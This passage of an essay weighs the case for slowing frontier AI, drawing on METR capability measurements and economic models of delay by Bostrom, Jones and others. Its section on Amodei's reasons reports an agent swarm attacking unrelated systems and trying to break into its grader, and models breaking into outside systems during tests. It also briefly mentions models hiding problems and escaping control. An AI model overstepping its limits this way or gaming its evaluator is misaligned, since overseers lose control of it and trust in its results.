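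A slower pace is meant to reduce harm from misuse by giving defenders more time to prepare. In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might soon follow. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in software, but a hospital or a water company may take months to install the fixes. If these organizations get those months before attackers have similar tools, they are safer even though the tools eventually spread.

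Biological defence is slower than cyber defence because vaccines can't be distributed as quickly as software updates. A delay would help if governments used it to improve disease monitoring and build vaccine factories. If they did not, or if no good defence exists, it would only postpone an attack, though each extra year without a man-made pandemic would still be valuable.

AI could concentrate power by letting a ruler or company do without the soldiers, officials and workers who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Faster progress makes any lead more valuable. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, a developer six months ahead of its rivals can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as theirs. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks about 3.2 times as long. Courts and legislatures, which are supposed to check such power, do not speed up to match.

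However, a slowdown could make this danger worse. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power, because somebody has to decide who may build what, and that it could help authoritarian governments gain ground. The case for slowing down is therefore weaker here than for loss of control, and depends much more on who is in charge of the slowdown.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

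In January 2026, Amodei already called AI an existential risk but thought slowing it was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel (2026) recalls this in the introduction to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, a French translation of Amodei's later essay. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reversed his position on slowing AI and wanted AI companies to pace their development.

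Amodei accepts much of what accelerationists say about AI's benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But two developments convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough.

Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models are helping to build their successors. This is an early stage of recursive self-improvement, with people still involved. He fears that, if left unchecked, it could outpace developers' ability to understand and control what they build.

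His other reason was a security incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Without being asked, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to break into the system that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its developers' wishes, could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

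Other companies had similar but less severe incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described how its own models broke into outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real, though Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions.

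The incidents are good evidence that present training methods can produce agents that ignore limits in pursuit of a goal, but much weaker evidence about timing. Amodei's six to twelve months is a forecast of how quickly capabilities will grow, which anyone can check by September 2027.

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because its supporters could not say what they would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive or hack. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". But researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how AI goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment.

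Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four kinds of work he has in mind:

- *Operational excellence* means running the laboratory well, by monitoring models, isolating them during tests and removing mistakes from their training.
- *Alignment* means training models to behave as intended.
- *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model, which Amodei hopes could work a little like a brain scan.
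- *Testing and evaluation* needs a wider range of tests, because more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems.

Amodei also wants to give the public more time to debate how society should use AI.

This is a good answer to the charge that a slowdown would waste time, but his objection to a pause in 2023 applies less widely than he suggests. Weak models may have been useless for studying deception, but a parliament did not need a strong model to set up a regulator. The comparison with bacteria could also undermine his own argument, because researchers may find in a few years that the models of 2026 were too unlike the dangerous ones to have taught them what they needed.

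Eli Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a year or two is much too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that researchers are close to knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. The disagreement is partly about how hard the problem is. Two years of better practice could prevent many failures if most come from careless training and poor tests, but two years may only produce better descriptions of the failures if alignment needs a scientific understanding that nobody yet has. The summer's incidents fit either view. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts more weight on human choices, arguing that the risks depend heavily on how people build and govern AI.

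### How fast is AI improving?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. It assumes that a model's chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer, in the form

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls off. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. A model with a 24-hour horizon is less reliable than it sounds. If β were 0.7, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about six hours.

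METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of the tasks involve software.

Statisticians have found the trend in METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the times recorded for humans to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

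Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Measuring progress by task length thus overstates some of the early gains, but the finding casts less doubt on recent ones.

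Forecasters have struggled to predict these numbers. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, recalls predicting in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra 2026). In March, a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by then she thought her forecast was much too low. The November figure was 27 hours, so her January forecast may have been more accurate than her correction, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

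### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Amodei's concern about recursive self-improvement needs different evidence, because a steady trend in task length does not reveal its cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. The team then compared the growth of a combined benchmark score from March 2024 to October 2025 with its growth since.

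| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main calculation, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

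Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in the speed of research. AI improves through more training compute and through better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, making two in total. To reach four units while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so software progress must triple. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

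software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If software progress grows with the square root of labour and computing power stays fixed, doubling progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because the easiest improvements have already been made, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. The square root, which gives labour a weight of a half, is an assumption. With a weight of three-quarters, the multiples of four and nine would fall to about 2.5 and 4.3.

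Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires each speedup in research to produce another, even as problems get harder and computing power for experiments remains limited. METR's evidence makes this more plausible, but a year of faster progress is little evidence from which to project an intelligence explosion.

Readers also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so the public does not know how much goes to safety work, which a slower pace is supposed to help.

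Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up its research was more definite than its private one. In August it told the public that AI was making the research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a factor above two plausible, although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. Twice the earlier speed is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of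 progress.

One rival explanation is that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then went back to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this is defensible based on public models alone, but not once unreleased models are included. He was surprised that METR's staff had not expected the acceleration.

### What the sceptics doubt

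Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other work may not have gained as much. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

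This weakness makes an imminent superintelligence less likely, but it is also an argument for pacing. Designing tests for dangerous AI is safety work, while much capability research produces a score that a computer can check. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, safety research falls behind even though both speed up.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to the extrapolations, the tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time were 33 times as long as OpenAI measured on real work, and 41 times as long as Google measured. The length OpenAI measured also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be ahead of both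 companies. Naam's evidence is also compatible with METR's, because researchers can work much faster by giving AI many small pieces of a project, even if it cannot finish the whole project alone.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine the pace of AI's effects. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals and schools, which must retrain staff and rewrite rules before a new tool makes much difference. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, since criminal gangs can adopt tools without a formal purchasing process, or about AI companies' own research.

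Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, expects full automation much later than Cotra's extrapolation would suggest. In a November debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a median estimate of 2040. But he also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Someone can therefore think rapid takeoff unlikely and still want to prepare for it, because a one-in-five chance within little more than two years is large if the result could be irreversible.

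### What would change each side's mind

People who expect runaway progress should become less worried if METR's next assessments show Anthropic's rate of improvement falling back towards its old level, or if shortages of computing power for experiments cancel out the gains from faster research. They should also worry less if companies' internal data keep showing that AI is limited to short pieces of real work while its benchmark scores rise sharply. Those who fear loss of control would need further evidence to be reassured, such as tests that reliably catch hidden faults before release and signs that the faults become rarer as models get stronger.

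Erdil and Naam should move towards shorter timelines if AI begins to complete long, messy research projects at several companies with little direction from staff. An early sign would be a set of AI-designed evaluations that METR's researchers wanted to use. To change their minds, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would have to see large effects without the slow organisational change they expect, for instance if a small group used AI to do serious damage before institutions could adapt. Anthropic could help settle part of the dispute much sooner by publishing data on its models' real work, as Naam asks, without giving away its methods.

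## What does waiting cost, and how can that be weighed against catastrophe?

Slowing AI would delay its benefits along with its dangers. Andreessen likens the resulting deaths to murder, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has since made a more careful case for the same worry. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient who is dying of severe heart disease and considering an operation that could kill them that day.

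Accelerationists say much the same about poverty. If AI makes economies grow faster, each year of delay is another year in which poor families go without the food, schooling and medicine that growth would have paid for. Advocates of pacing have to count these losses. Their size depends on what AI would have achieved during the delay.

### How much good would AI have done?

Economists' forecasts of AI's economic effects differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by at most about 0.55 per cent over ten years. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but still thought businesses were slow to adopt them. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and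 Lensman, 2024) cites a much higher forecast, that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to American growth every year until 2040.

The two forecasts cover slightly different things, but they give a sense of the range. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year. If Acemoglu's ceiling is right, delaying all the gains by a year would cost that person roughly $22 a year while the gains are building up, compared with about $1,400 at the top of the other forecast. Neither forecast allows for AI that could do most scientific research by itself, the kind many accelerationists have in mind.

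The medical benefits are harder to predict. AI already helps researchers to work out the shapes of proteins, find candidate drugs and read scans. Amodei hopes for much more, but companies have to test new drugs on people, which usually takes years, and most candidates fail. Trials of drugs against ageing could be especially slow, because researchers might have to wait a long time to see whether patients live longer. After that, somebody has to make the drug and pay for it. Bostrom himself thinks that systems just short of human-level AI are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then time to reach the whole world. Many poor people also still die of conditions that doctors have long known how to treat, such as vitamin A deficiency.

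Slow trials do not necessarily make delay less harmful. If every cure needs eight years of testing after its discovery, a discovery that comes a year later still delays the cure by a year, and the resulting deaths occur further in the future. But if researchers already have more candidate drugs than hospitals can test, trials of those drugs can continue during an AI slowdown, and a year's delay in AI delays cures by less than a year. Doctors and scientists would also keep the AI models they already have. Estimates that equate a year of AI progress with a year of medical progress therefore probably overstate the harm of slowing AI.

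### A calculation for people now alive

One can weigh the deaths against the danger by counting only people who are alive today. Suppose that a share *m* of them die each year, that earlier AI would have prevented a share *s* of those deaths, and that a slowdown delays AI by *D* years. On lives alone, the slowdown is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of everyone dying by more than

s × m × D.

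About 60 million of some 8 billion people die each year, so *m* is 0.75 per cent. If AI would have prevented half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 per cent of everyone alive. To save more lives than it loses in expectation, the delay therefore has to reduce the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.4 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to below 4.6 per cent.

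Whether this comparison favours delay depends on the estimated risk of extinction and on how much the delay would reduce it. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1 per cent cannot justify the delay on these terms, because even removing all of it would save only 8 million lives on average. But if the risk is 10 per cent and a year of extra safety work would remove a tenth of it, that reduction of 1 percentage point would save 80 million lives on average.

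The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions about a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|
| AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths | 0.075 percentage points |
| AI would have prevented half of deaths | 0.375 points |
| AI would have prevented nearly all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Half of deaths, but each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | About 0.09 points |
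| Half of deaths, and future generations together matter nine times as much as the living | About 0.04 points |

Delay does less harm when measured in years of life lost instead of lives, because most people who die in a given year are old or ill. An 80-year-old saved from a heart attack may die of something else a few years later, whereas extinction would also kill children with seventy years ahead of them. But this difference disappears if AI can stop ageing. An 80-year-old who dies before that happens loses as many centuries of life as a child would, and the reduction in risk needed to justify delay rises to as much as 0.75 percentage points.

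Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Extinction would prevent them from existing, while a year's delay would do them little harm, since they would be born into a world that had AI anyway. Even if all future generations together count only as much as the people now alive, the fall in risk needed to justify the delay is half as large.

### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom reaches very different conclusions about waiting depending on whether future people count fully or not at all.

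Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with what sounds like a very strong argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each star, then every century's delay in settling them would mean 10²³ people never live, or more than ten trillion for each second. With computers running simulated minds, he puts the figure at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

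He then draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose civilisation could use these resources for *L* years. A delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D/L* of everything the future could contain, while a reduction of Δp in the risk of extinction saves a fraction Δp of it. The delay is worthwhile if

D / L < Δp.

If *L* is a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 10 million years. A one-year delay is justified if it lowers the risk by more than one ten-millionth of a percentage point, which is millions of times less than the reduction required when only living people are counted. Someone who accepts these premises should hardly care about speed.

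The argument depends on the demanding premises that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death and that a life a billion years from now matters as much as one today. It also treats anything that permanently prevents a great future as equivalent to extinction. On this view, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point but had a 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent would do more harm than good, so even someone who cares only about the far future has reason to worry about how a pause would end.

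Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about those who already exist should put more weight on speed, since they want the living to survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper works out that view in detail. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would make everyone as unlikely to die as a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

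(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is striking but has little bearing on pacing, because hardly anyone who wants to slow AI down is choosing between now and never. Bostrom's more useful model lets people choose the date. Everyone faces a yearly risk of death *m₀* before the launch and a much smaller one, *m₁*, after a successful launch. The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at *p₀*, and safety research reduces it at a steady rate *r*. The launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is

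t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or immediately if that number is negative. Some of the results are:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
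| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when safety research makes steady but moderate progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die during the wait while safety improves little.

Bostrom chose a value for *m₀* that makes these waits too short. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life if the risk of dying never changes. But the real risk is low for most people now and rises steeply in old age. By his own count of deaths, only about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, so his value more than triples the number of deaths during a short delay. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, his formula gives a wait of eight months with his death rate and about eleven years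 with 0.75 per cent. People now alive will get older during the wait, so their death rate will rise, but even at 1 per cent the best wait is a little under nine years. Someone who accepts every other part of Bostrom's model could therefore support much longer delays than those in his tables.

Some of his other refinements favour waiting, and others favour launching sooner. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, centuries of extra life are worth less to them and the case for caution is stronger. For instance, with a 50 per cent starting risk and safety work that removes 1 per cent of it each year, this discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life today, launching now is best again.

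Bostrom also doubts that safety research progresses steadily. He expects it to move fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system and use it in their research. He concludes that it may be best to move quickly to that point and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023 but wanting to slow down now is similar. A serious weakness of Bostrom's plan is that the system could become dangerous while its developers are still studying it, and the incidents of summer 2026 suggest that this can happen.

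Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" under present circumstances. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one critic objected that ordinary people want their children to live well and do not want the world to end, and that counting only their own remaining years ignores this. Another pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everyone's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he considers the paper's approach only one part of a sensible view, not correct by itself. A more sympathetic commenter pointed to falling birth rates as a sign that people care little about distant generations, and to a survey in which people asked directly about human extinction did not treat it as uniquely bad.

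Most people probably hold a view in between, caring a great deal about people alive now and somewhat about those who come later. Even moderate concern for future people means that a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a delay, which makes Bostrom's 2026 results a poor guide to policy. But the deaths during a delay would still matter on this view, whereas his 2003 argument would make them unimportant.

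People alive today would also prefer different launch dates. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a date that suits a healthy 25-year-old may come too late for a 75-year-old with cancer. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should move somewhat faster, though some of the worst off will still prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren.

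### How much risk is wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford asks a related question about money. In the simplest model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a proportion *g* each year but carries a yearly chance δ of ending the human race. It is worth running for another year as long as

δ × v(c) < g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. Americans behave as though a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. If AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the risk costs people 6 per cent of a year's consumption and the growth gives them 10, so they should accept it. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent and they should not start. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate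 the trade-off, and chose the fast growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar. How quickly this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists describe with a number γ:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

Here *u* is how well off a person is, *c* is consumption, and *ū* is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. As γ approaches 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption makes a person better off by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

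With γ = 2 and current American consumption set to 1, Jones's figures give u(c) = 7 − 1/c. An average American's well-being is then 6, and even infinite wealth could not raise it above 7. That is a gain of only a sixth, so it would be foolish to accept a large chance of death to get it. In the simple model, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, people with γ = 1 should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise their consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. People with γ = 2 should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent total risk of extinction.

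The same reasoning applies to differences between rich and poor. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent a year and γ is 2. The average American should refuse to run the AI at all. But for someone who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth only two and a half years' consumption, and they would be better off running it for about five years. The accelerationist argument from poverty is therefore strongest when poor people would receive the gains. Extra wealth that went mostly to people who were already rich would be a weak reason to endanger anyone.

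Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI or not, with a one-off risk of extinction, and allows for AI that also helps people to live longer. The highest risk worth accepting is:

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, lifespans doubled | Infinite wealth, same lifespans | Infinite wealth, lifespans doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
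| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

To people with γ at 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years matters far more than infinite wealth. Extra goods become less valuable as people accumulate them, but an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction. A rough calculation shows where the high figures come from. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and people have a 1 per cent yearly chance of dying, so the rest of a life is worth 1/0.02, or 50, present years. If AI halves the death rate, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. A 75 per cent chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so people should accept a risk of extinction of up to 25 per cent for longer lives alone.

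Giving the future more weight widens the gap between these results. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy that future. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent in one of Jones's examples, because so many future people would live longer. That example holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths also make the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example without this effect, the highest acceptable risk is 50 per cent.

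Jones and Bostrom report different headline numbers, but in both models people should run very large risks only if AI makes their lives much longer. If it mainly makes them richer, and γ is 2 or more, the highest risk they should accept is a few per cent. Many economists think γ is above 1, though nobody has observed people choosing between extinction and enormous wealth. The prospect of much longer lives is therefore central to the case for haste, but it is also the benefit with the least evidence.

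These limits also do not show that AI should come now. A patient with no alternative may rightly accept a 20 per cent risk of dying in surgery, but would be unwise to accept it if the surgeon could cut the risk to 10 per cent by preparing for another month. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include pauses in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post about the paper, and some pauses are worthwhile in the version with code corrected in August 2025. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they should accept less risk than his tables suggest.

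### Waiting to learn

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a different reason to go slowly, which is that people may discover a danger before they depend on the technology. In their model, which concerns adoption rather than invention, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. For example, schools that rely on chatbots might be unable to give them up after finding that pupils were learning less.

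A sector should switch when the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ].

The left side is the extra output from the new technology. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the probability that the technology is the dangerous kind, λ is how quickly a disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains the losses to such a sector. It would lose the old technology's output, which grows at rate gₒ, and suffer damage δ, partly offset by what the new technology still produces. This net damage grows at rate gₙ. The rate at which people discount the future is ρ.

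As years pass without a disaster, people can become more confident that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example that starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and in which a dangerous technology would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. The sectors where a disaster would do least damage should therefore adopt first, and the others should follow as the evidence accumulates. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, damages are between one and five times a sector's output, and there is an even chance of being unable to switch back.

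It takes almost 60 years if the new technology adds 1.8 points. A more capable technology also does more damage if people misuse it, and a fast-growing economy loses relatively little by waiting. The equation implies that the faster technology should start sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because its benefits are larger. It should be slower only in reaching the sectors where it could do the most harm.

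The 60-year figure is a poor reason to think AI needs half a century, because it depends on people discounting the future at 4 per cent a year while the damage grows at 3.8 per cent. At those rates, a permanent harm counts as much as 500 years of damage at its present level. With the slower technology, it counts as much as about 71 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also reduce the losses from waiting by assuming that the new technology keeps improving however few people use it, whereas AI companies pay for new models partly with revenue from old ones. If damages are small compared with the benefits, their model gives the more familiar result that faster growth justifies faster, though still gradual, adoption.

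The model offers good support for the more modest conclusion that, when a harm is irreversible and people can learn about it by waiting without losing much, they should try the technology first where mistakes are easy to correct. Private firms will not do this reliably, because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that was disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that reflect the harm in each sector, or rules that keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

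But people learn little by waiting if they can discover a danger only by using the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that can learn both by waiting and by expanding a technology. It learns more by expanding but may not be able to undo the expansion, while waiting is safer but postpones the benefits. They show that an adjustable speed limit gives a regulator the best guarantee against bad outcomes when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or how much it cares about harm to others. The limit caps how far the firm can scale up in each period, and the regulator raises it as good evidence comes in. The firm can still go more slowly if it has private information that something is wrong.

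The lesson is harder to apply to loss of control. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, sectors can adopt the technology at different times, and a hospital that does not use it is safe from it. But an AI system that escaped from a company's computers could harm people who had never used it. A government could follow all their advice on adoption and still not prevent this, because the company would already be running the dangerous system internally.

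### Is the danger per year or per step?

How much a delay improves safety depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the danger from each month that people operate a model of a given capability, and step hazard is the danger from each advance to a more capable model.

Suppose running today's best models carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Taking two extra years to move beyond them would add almost 2 percentage points of risk. Accelerationists can use this to argue against a slowdown, especially if better AI would help defend against attacks that use existing models. Suppose instead that the danger lies in training each new generation, with a 2 per cent risk every time. Five more generations carry a total risk of nearly 10 per cent, whether they take five years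 or fifteen. Slowing down doesn't change that total unless people use the time to make the next step safer.

One can combine both kinds of danger with the lives lost to delay. Let *P* be the remaining risk from advancing to much more capable AI, *r* the proportion of that risk that a year of safety work removes, and *h* the yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI that already exists. For people now alive, and counting only lives, another year of delay is worthwhile if approximately

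r × P > h + s × m.

If *P* is 10 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, a year's delay lowers *P* by 1 percentage point. Preventable deaths during that year offset about 0.4 points of this gain, so the delay is worthwhile as long as existing AI has less than a 0.6 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone. If safety work removes only a fiftieth of the risk each year, the gain is 0.2 points and the delay leads to more deaths than it prevents. As *P* shrinks, each further year of delay gains less, until it is better to go ahead.

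Gan notes that nobody has measured *r*, the amount of protection safety research provides, although the case for pacing depends on it. His own estimates start from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, whose worked example puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 per cent if development goes at full speed. In one of his policies, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original path of development, reaching every milestone the same number of months late. Because its computing power has grown during the delay, it can keep to the original pace with a smaller share and put the rest into more safety research. Even if safety research is only a little more productive than the minimum needed for any policy to work, this cuts the risk to 8 per cent, and customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of five years' AI services. If research is as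 productive as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and they lose about 4 per cent. These large benefits for modest losses follow from a very high starting risk and an optimistic guess about research, not from any measurement.

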